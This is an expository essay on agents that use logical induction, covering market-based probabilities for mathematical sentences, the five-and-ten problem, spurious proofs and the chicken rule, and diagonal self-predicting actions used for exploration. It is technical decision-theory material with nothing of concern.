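# Exploration and Unpredictable Action in Agents That Use Logical Induction

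## Agents whose beliefs are market prices

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as an account of good reasoning about logic when computing time is limited. The statements include claims about what a given computer program will output. Because an agent is treated here as a computer program, it can use these probabilities to estimate how likely it is to take an action and how well things will go if it does. It can then choose the action it expects to turn out best.

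An agent of this kind learns the consequences of an action mainly by taking it. If it never does, its estimate of them may stay wrong indefinitely. The obvious remedy is exploration, which means occasionally taking an action for a reason other than its expected utility. Exploration is unusually difficult here because the agent is deterministic and assigns probabilities to its own behaviour, so it needs a way to act that it does not predict.

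### Uncertainty about a calculation

A deterministic agent returns the same action every time it is given the same inputs. Anyone who has its source code and inputs has all the information that determines its action, but they may still not know what the action will be if they have not run the program. The agent is in the same position while it deliberates, because its action is the output of a calculation that has not finished. One step of that calculation may be to estimate how likely each possible output is.

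Garrabrant and colleagues call this logical uncertainty and distinguish it from empirical uncertainty, which concerns facts in the outside world. They imagine a computer whose output an observer cannot guess. The output might depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see, in which case more thought will not help. If the program instead reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, the observer can calculate the answer.

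Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digit. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A true statement of arithmetic follows from "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of that sum, before doing any work. The same holds for an agent's action. If the agent's program in fact returns "left", a reasoner who knows the program must give "left" probability 1 and "right" probability 0 from the start, which leaves nothing to deliberate about. Worse, the probability of any outcome given "right" is undefined, because the conditional probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, which is zero here.

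Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem to I. J. Good in 1950. Several philosophers have proposed suspending the law about implications until someone has proved the implication in question, but this leaves open which probabilities to assign in the meantime.

### Sentences as shares

Logical induction uses a market to assign probabilities to logical sentences. On day n, each sentence S has a price P_n(S) between 0 and 1. One share of S pays a dollar if S is true and nothing if S is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 percent. The days are stages of a computation, and each stage has more computing time than the one before.

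Information enters through a deductive process, a list of proved sentences that only grows. In the paper's standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. It may take an enormous number of days for a sentence about a long-running program to appear on the list, but its price is supposed to be good well before then.

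A population of traders improves the prices. A trader is a program that produces orders to buy and sell sentences on each day n, in a running time that grows only polynomially with n (n² steps, for example, but not 2ⁿ). Its orders may depend on all prices up to and including the current day's, but must do so continuously, so that a slight change in a price changes the orders only slightly. The orders need not depend on what a sentence is about. One trader in the paper compares the price of S with the price of "not not S" and, whenever the two differ, buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one in proportion to the gap.

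The construction depends on the continuity requirement. If a continuous trader buys a sentence at one price and sells it at a higher one, there is some price in between at which it does neither. There might be no such price for a trader that could jump from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, and a sentence that refers to its own price would give a trader reason to jump like this.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds possible on each day, is bounded below but not above. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, following the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A world is possible on day n if every sentence proved by then is true in it. Possible worlds may still contain contradictions that no proof has yet exposed.

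Suppose, for instance, that the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day t, the trader has risked at most t times 50 cents and gains 50 cents every day from then on, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose it buys ten shares of S at 20 cents and ten of R at 30 cents, for five dollars in all, and then "S or R" is proved. At least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the holdings are worth at least ten dollars.

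A logical inductor is a computable sequence of price lists that no efficiently computable trader exploits. This condition, the logical induction criterion, weakens an older test of rational belief, the Dutch book argument, on which a rational person never accepts a set of bets that is sure to lose. Passing the older test requires knowing every logical fact that a bookmaker might know. A logical inductor is tested only against traders that run in polynomial time, and it may lose a finite sum to any of them.

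This condition implies that the price of each sentence converges to a limit, and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. It also implies that if a fast program can write out a sequence of theorems, one for each day, then the price on day n of the nth theorem tends to 1, however hard the theorems are to prove. The price often gets close to 1 long before the deductive process reaches the theorem. If efficient traders can find no pattern in a sequence, the prices converge to the frequency with which its sentences are true. For example, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" settles at about 10 percent, if those digits really are hard to predict. Results of this kind also apply to sentences of the form "the agent takes this action on day n", because they are easy to write out.

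### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by building one. On day n, their algorithm uses the first n traders from a fixed list of all efficient traders. It makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b, and scales down each copy's orders so that the copy can never lose more than b dollars in any world consistent with what has been proved so far. It then adds up the orders, weighting those from the copy of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The sum behaves like one large trader, which they call a trading firm.

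Next the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Consider a rule that raises the price of every sentence the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of every sentence it wants to sell, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the firm either doesn't trade in a sentence, buys it for a full dollar, or sells it for nothing, so it can't profit. The algorithm tries one set of rational prices after another until it comes close enough to such a point that the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever world is the real one. The firm's total gain over all days is therefore at most a dollar. If some trader on the list exploited the market, the firm would hold a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited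 gains and could lose at most two dollars on everything else, so its own gains would be unlimited too. Because the firm's gains are limited, no trader on the list can exploit the market.

Because of the weights, all copies of the first trader on the list can together cost the firm at most one dollar, copies of the second 50 cents, copies of the third 25 cents, and so on. Traders near the top therefore have much more influence on early prices than traders further down. The proof works for any order of the list, so there are many logical inductors, and they can disagree with one another for a very long time. The extra influence can harm an agent, because a well-funded trader near the top may bet on claims about the agent's options that nothing ever tests.

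The guarantees also don't cover any particular day. If every price on day 23 were set to zero, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because the market can lose only a finite amount of money over a finite number of bad days. No computable rule gives the number of days after which the price of a provable sentence will stay close to 1. With such a rule, a program could decide whether any sentence has a proof by searching for the proof while watching for a price that is too low after the day the rule gives. The program would eventually find one or the other, because the limiting price of an unprovable sentence is below 1. But no program can decide provability for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic. "Logical Induction" calls the algorithm's running time "abysmal" and says the algorithm is not intended for practical use. It compares the algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's theory of inductive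 inference, which describes an ideal predictor that no computer can run but that has helped people think about prediction.

### Bets that depend on an action

To choose between actions, an agent needs an expected utility for each one. Let U be the utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and defined by a formula, so that its value is a matter of calculation. The market prices sentences rather than quantities, so Garrabrant and colleagues define the expectation of U using the prices of sentences about U. For precision k, it is the average of the prices of the k sentences "U > 0", "U > 1/k", "U > 2/k", up to "U > (k−1)/k". On day n they use precision n.

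An average of prices cannot exceed 1. A more obvious method would multiply a value from each small interval by the price of "U lies in this interval" and add the results, but that sum could exceed 1 because an immature market may put high prices on several intervals at once.

The conditional price of S given A follows the textbook definition, P_n(A and S) divided by P_n(A), but is capped at 1. The cap is needed because the market may still price "A and S" above A. If those prices were 0.12 and 0.01, for example, the uncapped ratio would be 12. Replacing each threshold price with its conditional price gives the expected utility conditional on an action.

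Behind the ratio stands a bet that a trader can actually make. A conditional contract is a bet on S given A that is void if A is false, and a trader can assemble one from ordinary shares. Write q for the conditional price. The trader buys one share of "A and S" and sells q shares of A. The purchase costs P_n(A and S), the sale brings in q times P_n(A), and these are the same amount, so the contract costs nothing to enter. What it pays depends on how things turn out:

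| Case | Share of "A and S" | q shares of A, sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and S are both true | 1 | −q | 1 − q |
| A is true, S is false | 0 | −q | −q |

If A is true, the trader has in effect bought S at price q. If A is false, no money changes hands, however unreasonable q was.

### One decision a day

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a minimal agent that acts on such prices. Each day it chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Its action on day n is A_n, either 5 or 10, and its utility is U_n = A_n/10. The agent computes the day's prices and takes the five if its expected utility is strictly higher conditional on A_n = 5 than on A_n = 10. Otherwise it takes the ten. This makes it an evidential agent, because it treats each possible action as evidence and judges how good the outcome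 is likely to be given that evidence.

The definition is circular because the agent's program contains the market algorithm, and the market prices sentences about that same program's output, such as "A_n = 5" and "A_n = 10". The circularity is harmless because Peano arithmetic can express claims about any computable function, including the agent, and the market can price these sentences without first running the agent to the end.

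Suppose the relevant prices on some day are as follows. Two thresholds are enough because the only possible utilities are 0.5 and 1.

| | A_n = 5 | A_n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the action | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Price of the action and U_n > 0 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Price of the action and U_n > 1/2 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Conditional price of U_n > 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Conditional price of U_n > 1/2 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
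| Conditional expected utility | 0.52 | 0.94 |

The agent compares 0.52 with 0.94 and takes the ten. Eventually the deductive process works through the agent's program and proves "A_n = 10" and "U_n = 1". Whoever bought "A_n = 10 and U_n > 1/2" at 69 cents collects a dollar. Contracts conditional on A_n = 5 are void, so those who backed the conditional price of 0.08 neither gain nor lose, even though that price happens to be nearly right.

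The price of "A_n = 5" would be lower than 25 cents in a market that had run for longer. The day's prices already determine the agent's choice, and a trader can read them as well as the agent can. As long as one expectation stays clearly above the other, traders can reliably profit by buying the action with the higher expectation, and the price of the other action falls towards zero. This is fine when the conditional prices are roughly right, as they are in the table, but if they wrongly favour the five, the same process can keep the agent choosing the five forever.

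## Why a good action can go untried forever

Garrabrant showed that with some logical inductors, the agent that chooses between the two bills ends up taking the five every day forever. This happens even though the ten brings a utility of 1 instead of 0.5 and the agent's program favours the ten in a tie.

### A trader whose wrong bets never settle

His example is a market that works much like the standard algorithm, except that one trader starts with most of the money. It trades conditional contracts until the expected utility is about 0.5 given A_n = 5, which is correct, and about 0 given A_n = 10, where the correct value is 1.

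Suppose that on some day a share of "A_n = 10" costs 2 cents and a share of "A_n = 10 and U_n > 1/2" costs 0.06 cents. The conditional price of U_n > 1/2 given the ten is then 3 percent. That is far too low, so other traders may try to buy. The wealthy trader has enough money to keep selling to them, so the price hardly moves. For each share of "A_n = 10 and U_n > 1/2" it sells for 0.06 cents, it buys 0.03 shares of "A_n = 10" for the same amount. If the agent took the ten, the trader would pay out a dollar and get back 3 cents. But the agent expects a utility of about 0.5 from the five and about 0 from the ten, so it takes the five. Both kinds of share are then worthless, and the trader breaks even.

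The trader also loses nothing on its other bets, because taking the five does bring a utility of 0.5. The next day it has the same money and can do the same thing again. The traders who backed the ten were right, but their contracts are void too, so they never earn the money they would need to outbid it.

This depends on how quickly the bets settle. Until the deductive process proves "A_n = 5", there are still possible worlds in which the agent took the ten, and the trader's budget has to cover its losses there. Garrabrant therefore assumes that the values of A_n and U_n are available by day n + 1. If they take longer, the trader can bet only on a sparser series of days, each late enough for the previous bet to have settled. It then controls the agent's choice only on those days, but there are infinitely many of them.

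A logical inductor's guarantee that its prices for an easily listed sequence of theorems tend to 1 does not rule this out. The guarantee applies to "If A_n = 10, then U_n = 1", which follows from the definition of U_n. But this statement is false only if the agent takes the ten and gets something other than 1, so its price must be close to 1 whenever the price of "A_n = 10" is close to zero. The conditional price of U_n > 1/2 given the ten is then a ratio of two tiny prices, and the guarantee constrains those prices without constraining their ratio. For example, if the price of "A_n = 10" is a hundredth of a cent, the if-then statement has a price of at least 99.99 cents in a market whose prices are consistent with each other, while the conditional price can still be 3 percent.

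Garrabrant proved that a bad market exists, but did not show how common such markets are. In the discussion of his post, a commenter asked whether one trader holding most of the wealth is typical of the difficulty or a special case. The reply was that nobody can analyse the dynamics of logical inductors very precisely, so researchers often have to reason about the worst case. That seems a fair defence of the example as a counterexample, since any proof that the agent learns to take the ten would have to rule it out. The example is weaker evidence about what a typical logical inductor would do.

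### Whether the agent is making a mistake

No trader in this market is losing money, and the agent predicts its own behaviour very well. According to an interpretation that appeared in 2026, the agent isn't making a mistake, because the order in which the algorithm lists its traders gives a logical inductor something like built-in preferences, without an explicit utility function. On this view, the agent prefers the five, U_n = A_n/10 is a poor description of what it wants, and listing the traders in a different order can make it take the ten.

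This is less odd under the definition in *An Informal Definition of Goals for Embedded Agents* (Vazquez Nuñez, 2026), where an agent's goals are events that are likely according to its model of itself, but only if it acts to bring them about. Holding a five-dollar bill at the end of the day is a goal because the market assigns it a very high probability and it depends on what the agent does. Holding a ten-dollar bill also depends on the agent's action, but the market assigns it a very low probability, so it does not count as a goal.

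The preference reading explains why the behaviour is so stable, and how two agents with the same program, the same utility formula and equally good logical inductors can still behave differently forever. Under this reading, the behaviour might end if the agent's preference for fives caused prediction errors, because some wealthy trader would then be pushing up the price of "A_n = 10" and might eventually win. But Garrabrant's market has no such errors to profit from.

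But this reading ignores the difference between wanting the five and being wrong about the ten, and the agent's behaviour in slightly altered problems suggests that the difference is real. Suppose the five-dollar bill became worthless. Contracts conditional on taking the five do settle, so the market would learn that the five brings nothing, and the expected utility given A_n = 5 would fall to about 0. The agent would then take the ten on some day, if only because of a tie. An agent that simply liked fives would keep taking them. Or suppose the agent were forced to take the ten on several days. The wealthy trader would lose its money, the conditional prices would improve, and the agent would then choose the ten without being forced, using the same utility formula as before. This looks much more like the correction of a mistaken belief than a change of preference, though it could be described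 as the latter.

Using the order of traders to model preference also has a problem. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a forum post that treats language models as systems that predict their own behaviour, compares a lasting drive to a bias that makes other beliefs adapt to it, and suggests that the traders with outsized budgets might represent such biases. The post says that traders do not yet provide "a fully satisfying account of inductive biases", but treats this as a technical matter with candidate fixes. One difficulty is that the algorithm must eventually run every trader, however late it comes in the list, because even a tiny share of unlimited gains is unlimited. By contrast, a limited reasoner never considers some possibilities, and this is part of its bias. One possible fix is to protect the market only against traders that are simple by some measure, and to list the simplest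 first.

Reordering the traders doesn't help much either, because to put the right trader first, a designer must already know what the untried action would lead to.

### When the false belief has a proof

Agents that reason by proof instead of probability can also get the same choice wrong, and in one respect their failure is more thorough, because they can prove that the ten is worse. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, works through an example.

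The agent and its universe are programs that can each refer to the other's source code. The universe outputs whatever the agent outputs, so taking the five gives 5 and taking the ten gives 10. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs about its options. If it finds a proof that taking the five leads to x, taking the ten leads to y, and x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect the search to fail, since the five is not better.

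With enough time, however, the search succeeds. Consider the following sentence, P: "If the agent outputs 5, the universe outputs 5, and if the agent outputs 10, the universe outputs 0." The argument runs like this:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent will find it, see that 5 is greater than 0, and take the five.
2. The universe then outputs 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent has not output 10. In logic, an if-then statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after "then", so the second half of P is true as well.
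4. So if P has a proof, P is true. Steps 1 to 3 use only the source code of the two programs, so the proof system can carry them out itself.
5. Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955, states that whenever a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P", it can prove P. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the five.

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can prove "if P has a proof, then P" only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the statement looks like a harmless expression of trust that a system could assert about any sentence. In this example, the statement is true because the agent's code makes it respond to any proof of P with an action that makes P true.

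Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof, and use "spurious counterfactual" for the broader problem of an agent avoiding an action because its reasoning wrongly marks that action as bad. The two agents get stuck for somewhat different reasons. For the agent with a market, the statement about the ten is a bad bet that never settles. The agent with proofs is stuck because "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is a true statement of logic, and it is true because the agent doesn't take the ten. Its reasoning contains no error for more thinking to correct.

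Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is a little unfair to the agent, because its program treats the five and the ten differently. A fairer program would look for proofs about what each action brings and take whichever action looked better. Its choice then depends on which proofs it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, since it is very easy to prove that each bill gives its face value. But a spurious proof can also be short, and it gets hardly any longer as the universe becomes more complicated, because it doesn't require working out what happens if the agent takes the ten. If we replace the universe with one that provably behaves the same way but is harder to predict, the agent will again find a spurious proof first.

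### The chicken rule

The usual fix for proof-based agents is the chicken rule. Before considering any payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take a certain action, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that action.

Suppose there were a spurious proof that taking the ten leads to 0. There is also a short proof that taking the ten leads to 10, because the universe outputs whatever the agent outputs. The universe can't output both, so the two proofs together prove that the agent does not take the ten. If the agent's first search runs long enough to find this combined proof, the chicken rule makes the agent take the ten, and the system has proved something false. So as long as the system proves only true statements, the agent can't find a spurious proof. The argument for P fails at step 1, because a proof of P would now make the agent take the ten, which would make P false.

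The rule never forces the agent to take a bad action, since in a sound system the agent never finds a proof that triggers it. The rule works because the agent would take the ten if it found such a proof.

One commenter on Garrabrant's post pointed out that some idealised agents with a halting oracle don't need the rule. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program ever stops. A program that searches for a proof stops exactly when there is one, so the oracle can tell the agent whether a sentence has a proof of any length. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst, checks whether there is a proof that some action leads to each one, and takes the first action with such a proof. A spurious proof that taking the five leads to 10 would make this agent take the five and receive 5. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so a sound system,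 which proves only true statements, cannot contain it. The commenter concluded that the first of Garrabrant's obstacles comes only from approximating an ideal agent with limited computing power.

### How far proofs can help a market

Sam Eisenstat agreed that ideas about provability can fix the five-and-ten problem, even for an agent that uses a logical inductor. He proposes making the market obey propositional logic (the rules for "and", "or" and "not") every day, instead of only in the limit, and giving every sentence that already has a proof a price of exactly 1.

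Once "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" has a proof, the wealthy trader can no longer push down the conditional price of "U_n > 1/2" given "A_n = 10". The proven statement has a price of 1, so the price of "A_n = 10 and U_n is not 1" is exactly 0 instead of merely small. All of the price of "A_n = 10", however small, must then come from worlds in which the agent gets a utility of 1. If "A_n = 10" costs a hundredth of a cent, so does "A_n = 10 and U_n > 1/2", and the conditional price is 1. As long as the price of "A_n = 10" isn't exactly zero, the agent compares 0.5 with 1 and takes the ten.

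Eisenstat did not think this solved the problem Garrabrant was after. The five-and-ten problem is only an illustration, and in it the agent can prove what each action leads to. The interesting cases are those in which the agent cannot prove this with the computing power it has and must generalise from what happened before. Suppose the second bill's value depends on a calculation that takes far longer than a day. The market cannot fix any if-then statement about that value at 1 in time. The only evidence comes from earlier days on which the agent took that bill, and if there were none, the wealthy trader can do what it did before. Eisenstat would have liked to carry over more ideas from proof-based agents, but he suspected that learning from experience is a different kind of problem that needs new ideas.

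His distinction seems right, and it limits what the five-and-ten example can show. The agent's failure there looks absurd because any reader can see what the ten is worth. Without an easy proof, the value is much less obvious to a reader, and the agent has only a low estimate of it and no experience that would raise the estimate.

### Uncertainty is not the same as trying

Even if an agent's programmers know its code perfectly, its hardware can fail, so each action keeps some small probability. *Embedded Agency* gives two reasons why this uncertainty often doesn't protect the agent from bad reasoning about its actions. First, an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the usual way within that 95 percent. Second, a probability above zero makes a conditional expectation well defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent almost always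 takes the path on the left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning, and other bad things are likely to follow. For this reason alone, it may go left every time, even if the path on the right is perfectly good.

As a remedy, a commenter suggested that new traders enter the market whenever the agent faces a decision, with enough money to keep the price of every action above some minimum. Each decision would then start from the assumption that any action might be taken, and the commenter hoped this would force the troublesome trader to lose its wealth.

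Newcomers who bid up the price of the untried action would not get the agent to take it, because the wealthy trader's bets are conditional contracts. Suppose the newcomers hold the price of "A_n = 10" at 5 cents instead of 2. The wealthy trader can hold the price of "A_n = 10 and U_n > 1/2" at 0.15 cents, which keeps the conditional price at 3 percent. The agent still takes the five, and the contracts are still void. The newcomers lose money, because they pay 5 cents a day for shares that turn out to be worthless. Any trader can sell them one share a day and gain 5 cents on it while risking only a limited sum. If the newcomers receive fresh money forever, these gains have no limit, and the market is no longer a logical inductor.

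The wealthy trader loses money only when the agent actually takes the ten, however likely the market considers that action. On each day that the agent takes it, the trader loses 97 cents on a contract it sold for 3 cents. The chicken rule could work without ever being triggered, because a single contradiction is enough to rule out a proof, but a bet can be corrected only on days when its condition comes true. This is why Garrabrant considered adding a clause that makes the agent take any action whose price falls too low.

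## Self-defeating actions that no trader can predict

With a clause of this kind, any very low price for "A_n = 10" is wrong. If traders respond by raising the price, the clause stops applying, and the higher price may be wrong instead. Such an action still has a reasonable price, because a logical inductor settles on a definite price for sentences that refer to their own price, and the clause makes "the agent takes this action" one of those sentences.

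### A sentence about its own price

Let p be a number between 0 and 1, and for each day n, let D_n be a sentence that is true exactly when the market's price for D_n on day n is below p. These diagonal sentences exist by Gödel's diagonal lemma, the standard tool for building self-referential sentences in arithmetic, and a fast program can write out one for each day.

Any confident price for D_n is wrong. With p = 0.8, a price of 99 cents makes the sentence false and a price of 1 cent makes it true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". They also imagine someone whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely the person is to give this very claim a probability below 80 percent at ten tomorrow morning. The more confident the person becomes in the claim, the less likely it is to be true, and vice versa. The person should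 end up so close to 80 percent that they can't tell whether the scanner will show a probability above or below it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor does the same, in that P_n(D_n) converges to p as n grows. They call this theorem paradox resistance.

Suppose it didn't, and on infinitely many days the price was below p by more than some fixed amount ε. The sentence is true on those days, so a trader can buy a share for less than p − ε and collect a dollar once the deductive process proves the sentence. The trader limits its risk by waiting for one share to settle before it buys the next. Every share it buys makes a profit and there are infinitely many such days, so its gains grow without limit. If the price were instead above p by more than ε on infinitely many days, the sentence would be false on those days, and a trader could sell shares and keep the money. With p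 = 0.1, a share bought at 5 cents brings a profit of 95 cents, and a share sold at 15 cents brings a profit of 15 cents. Either strategy would exploit the market, so neither kind of mispricing can happen on infinitely many days.

The proof has to use continuous orders, so the buyer's order is zero when the price is p or more, rises linearly as the price falls, and reaches a full share when the price is 1/n below p. The order is above zero only when D_n is true, so the size of the order multiplied by (1 − the truth value of D_n) is zero in every consistent world. A logical inductor must learn such relationships, so the size of the order multiplied by (1 − P_n(D_n)) tends to zero. But once n is at least 1/ε, a price more than ε below p makes the order a full share and the product more than 1 − p. The price can therefore be more than ε below p on only finitely many days. The argument for prices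 above p is symmetric.

### Why no trader may jump

If p were 0.5 and there were no continuity requirement, a trader could buy one share of D_n whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. It would gain 51 cents at a price of 49 cents, and 50 cents at a price of 50 cents. The trader would profit at any price, so logical inductors could not exist.

A continuous trader can only approximate this strategy. For example, if p = 0.1, a trader could order (0.1 − price)/0.01 shares, buying or selling at most one share. It buys a full share at 9 cents, half a share at 9.5 cents and nothing at 10 cents, and it sells half a share at 10.5 cents. If it is the only trader, the market can set the price at 10 cents and nobody trades. If a second trader buys 0.3 shares at any price, the two orders cancel at 10.3 cents, where the first trader sells 0.3 shares. The sentence is then false,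 and the second trader loses about 3 cents. If it did this every day, it would run out of money and could no longer push the price up.

The sentence is hard to predict because its truth depends on whether the price is above or below p, and that depends on a small imbalance between the orders of all the traders. Any trader that found a reliable pattern in the imbalance would trade on it, which would change the imbalance.

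The problem is older than logical induction. A forecaster is calibrated if an event happens on about 30 percent of the days when they give it a probability of about 30 percent, and likewise for other probabilities. David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed in 1985 that no deterministic forecaster can be sure of being calibrated. Whatever method the forecaster uses, the event could happen on exactly those days when the forecast is below 50 percent. It would then always happen after a forecast of 40 percent and never after a forecast of 60 percent.

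*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) describes two ways around this problem, both of which choose forecasts so that a gambler cannot get rich by betting against them. The first, introduced by Foster and Vohra, is to randomise the forecasts. Kakade and Foster noticed that some results of this kind need very little randomness. The second, which Levin essentially introduced and others later rediscovered, is to keep the forecasts deterministic and require the gambler's bets to depend continuously on them. The proof for random forecasts comes from the proof for continuous bets by blurring the gambler's moves.

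*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) applies the second idea to the calibration test itself. A deterministic forecaster can guarantee a continuous version of calibration. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem supplies the forecasts, just as it supplies the prices in the logical induction algorithm. Against the sequence that defeats ordinary calibration, the forecaster can keep its forecasts extremely close to one half. A continuous test treats forecasts of 49.99 percent and 50.01 percent almost alike, whereas a sharp test would separate them and show that the event always happens after the first and never after the second.

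The sentence can still jump from true to false at p, because only the traders have to be continuous. An agent can therefore use a perfectly sharp rule to choose its action, and the market will still work.

### Turning the sentence into an action

Garrabrant has shown how to do this with some very short programs. In the first, the agent chooses between left and right on each day n. It looks up the market's price for "A_n = left", goes left if the price is below one half, and otherwise goes right. In effect, it predicts what it will do and then does the opposite. Replacing one half by any other number p gives a biased version:

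- If P_n("A_n = left") < p, go left.
- Otherwise, go right.

If an agent goes left on day n exactly when that day's price of "A_n = left" is below p, then "A_n = left" is a diagonal sentence and going left is a diagonal action. Paradox resistance applies without change, so the price of "A_n = left" converges to p. A deterministic program can use this rule in place of a biased coin toss, including to try actions it would otherwise avoid.

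The following invented prices illustrate the rule for p = 0.1. The last column gives a trader's gain or loss from buying one share of "A_n = left", to the nearest cent.

| Day | Price of "left" | Action | Result of buying one share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | right | −40 cents |
| 2 | 0.03 | left | +97 cents |
| 3 | 0.12 | right | −12 cents |
| 4 | 0.107 | right | −11 cents |
| 5 | 0.104 | right | −10 cents |
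| 6 | 0.101 | right | −10 cents |
| 7 | 0.1006 | right | −10 cents |
| 8 | 0.0998 | left | +90 cents |
| 9 | 0.1003 | right | −10 cents |
| 10 | 0.1001 | right | −10 cents |
| 11 | 0.10004 | right | −10 cents |
| 12 | 0.10002 | right | −10 cents |

On the first two days the price is far from 0.1, and buyers or sellers profit easily. From day 3 on, a trader who buys one share a day spends about $1.03 on ten shares and gets back one dollar, so neither always buying nor always selling gains much. A trader that could jump between buying and selling would still profit every day, for example by buying on day 8 and selling on day 9. The continuous trader with the one-cent range buys only 0.02 shares on day 8 and sells only 0.03 shares on day 9, for profits of about 1.8 cents and 0.3 cents. It also profits every day, but its profits shrink as the price approaches 0.1, and in a logical inductor their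 total must stay finite. A real logical inductor might take far longer than twelve days to get this close, and the theorem gives no date by which it must.

The market can predict its own price for "A_n = left" closely, but not whether that price is below 10 cents, which decides the action. Another theorem in the logical induction paper, on introspection, implies that the market eventually assigns a probability close to 1 to the price being between 9 and 11 cents. It assigns only about 10 percent to the price being below 10 cents, because that claim is equivalent to "A_n = left".

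Garrabrant also used self-prediction for choices that are meant to be good instead of random. In his example, going left always wins and going right wins half the time. One of his programs copies the market's probability, q, that it went left, given that it won. To do this, it can use the rule above with q in place of p, and go left whenever the price of "left" is below q. If the price of "left" is x and the market's chances of winning are correct for each direction, then q is x/(x + (1 − x)/2), or 2x/(1 + x). A price of 1/2 gives 2/3, a price of 2/3 gives 4/5, and a price of 4/5 gives 8/9. Since q is higher than x at every price strictly between 0 and 1, the program goes left at all of those prices, instead of moving gradually towards the left as this sequence might suggest. Garrabrant points out that it ends up doing the same as a program that picks the option with the better chance of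 winning. Both still need some exploration, because at a price of zero q is also zero, and the market may never learn what going left is like.

### How often the agent goes left

Paradox resistance by itself doesn't imply that the agent goes left on a fraction p of days, because that property is only about prices. A price could approach 0.1 from above forever, and the agent would then never go left.

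A separate theorem, recurring unbiasedness, rules this out. Under this theorem, the average difference between each sentence's price and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false) has zero as a limit point, meaning that it comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. If the price stayed slightly above 0.1 forever, the average difference would tend to 0.1, and a trader could sell a share every day at about 10 cents without ever paying out. So the fraction of days on which the agent goes left must come arbitrarily close to p infinitely often.

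The theorem also covers weighted averages, as long as the weights add up to infinity, a fast program can write down the rule for computing them, and they depend continuously on prices. This shows how close to p the price must get. Suppose the weight on day n is zero when the price is p or more, and rises to 1 as the price falls to 2^(−n) below p. The agent goes left on every day with a positive weight. If these weights added up to infinity, the average difference between price and truth would tend to p − 1, which would contradict the theorem. Their sum is therefore finite, so on all but finitely many days the price is less than 2^(−n) below p. The same argument works for prices above p. Predicting the action on a late day n therefore requires knowing the price to at least about n binary digits.

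Recurring unbiasedness does not guarantee that the fraction of days settles at p. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the general difficulty with sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster are true if a certain very late digit of π is even, and false if it is odd. Fifty cents is a sensible price for each sentence. But the tenth cluster contains a billion sentences, about 90 percent of all the sentences so far, so by its end the overall fraction of true sentences is either at least 90 percent or at most about 10 percent. The fraction keeps swinging like this forever.

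Something similar might happen with a diagonal action. Asked how the version with p = 1/2 approaches one half, Garrabrant replied that the agent might go left a great many times in a row. The fraction of days on which it goes left still has one half as a limit point, as does the fraction within any easily computed sequence of days. The agent's choices are therefore unpredictable, but they are not independent of each other as coin tosses are.

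A stronger guarantee holds for days that are far enough apart. If a program can work out what happened on one day in the series before the next one arrives, the average difference between price and truth converges to zero. Together with paradox resistance, this means that the fraction of those days on which the agent goes left converges to p. For all days together, p is only guaranteed to be a limit point of that fraction. The days covered by the stronger guarantee may be very far apart, because working out an old action means recomputing an old price, and the standard algorithm is extremely slow.

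### What pseudorandom means

Garrabrant and colleagues have an exact definition of a sequence that looks random to a market. Take sentences S_1, S_2, and so on, each of which has a proof or a disproof. Let T_i be 1 if S_i is provable and 0 if it is not. Choose weights w_1, w_2, and so on between 0 and 1 that add up to infinity. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, for a given set of such weightings, if for every weighting in the set

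(w_1T_1 + … + w_nT_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n)

converges to p as n grows.

If all the weights are 0 or 1, a weighting picks out some of the sentences, and the definition requires a fraction p of them to be true. Fractional weights include sentences partially. For a logical inductor, the relevant weightings are those that a trader could use as its orders. The rule for the weights must be quick to produce, and any dependence on prices must be continuous. A sequence passes the test if no such weighting picks out a part of it that is true more often or less often than the rest.

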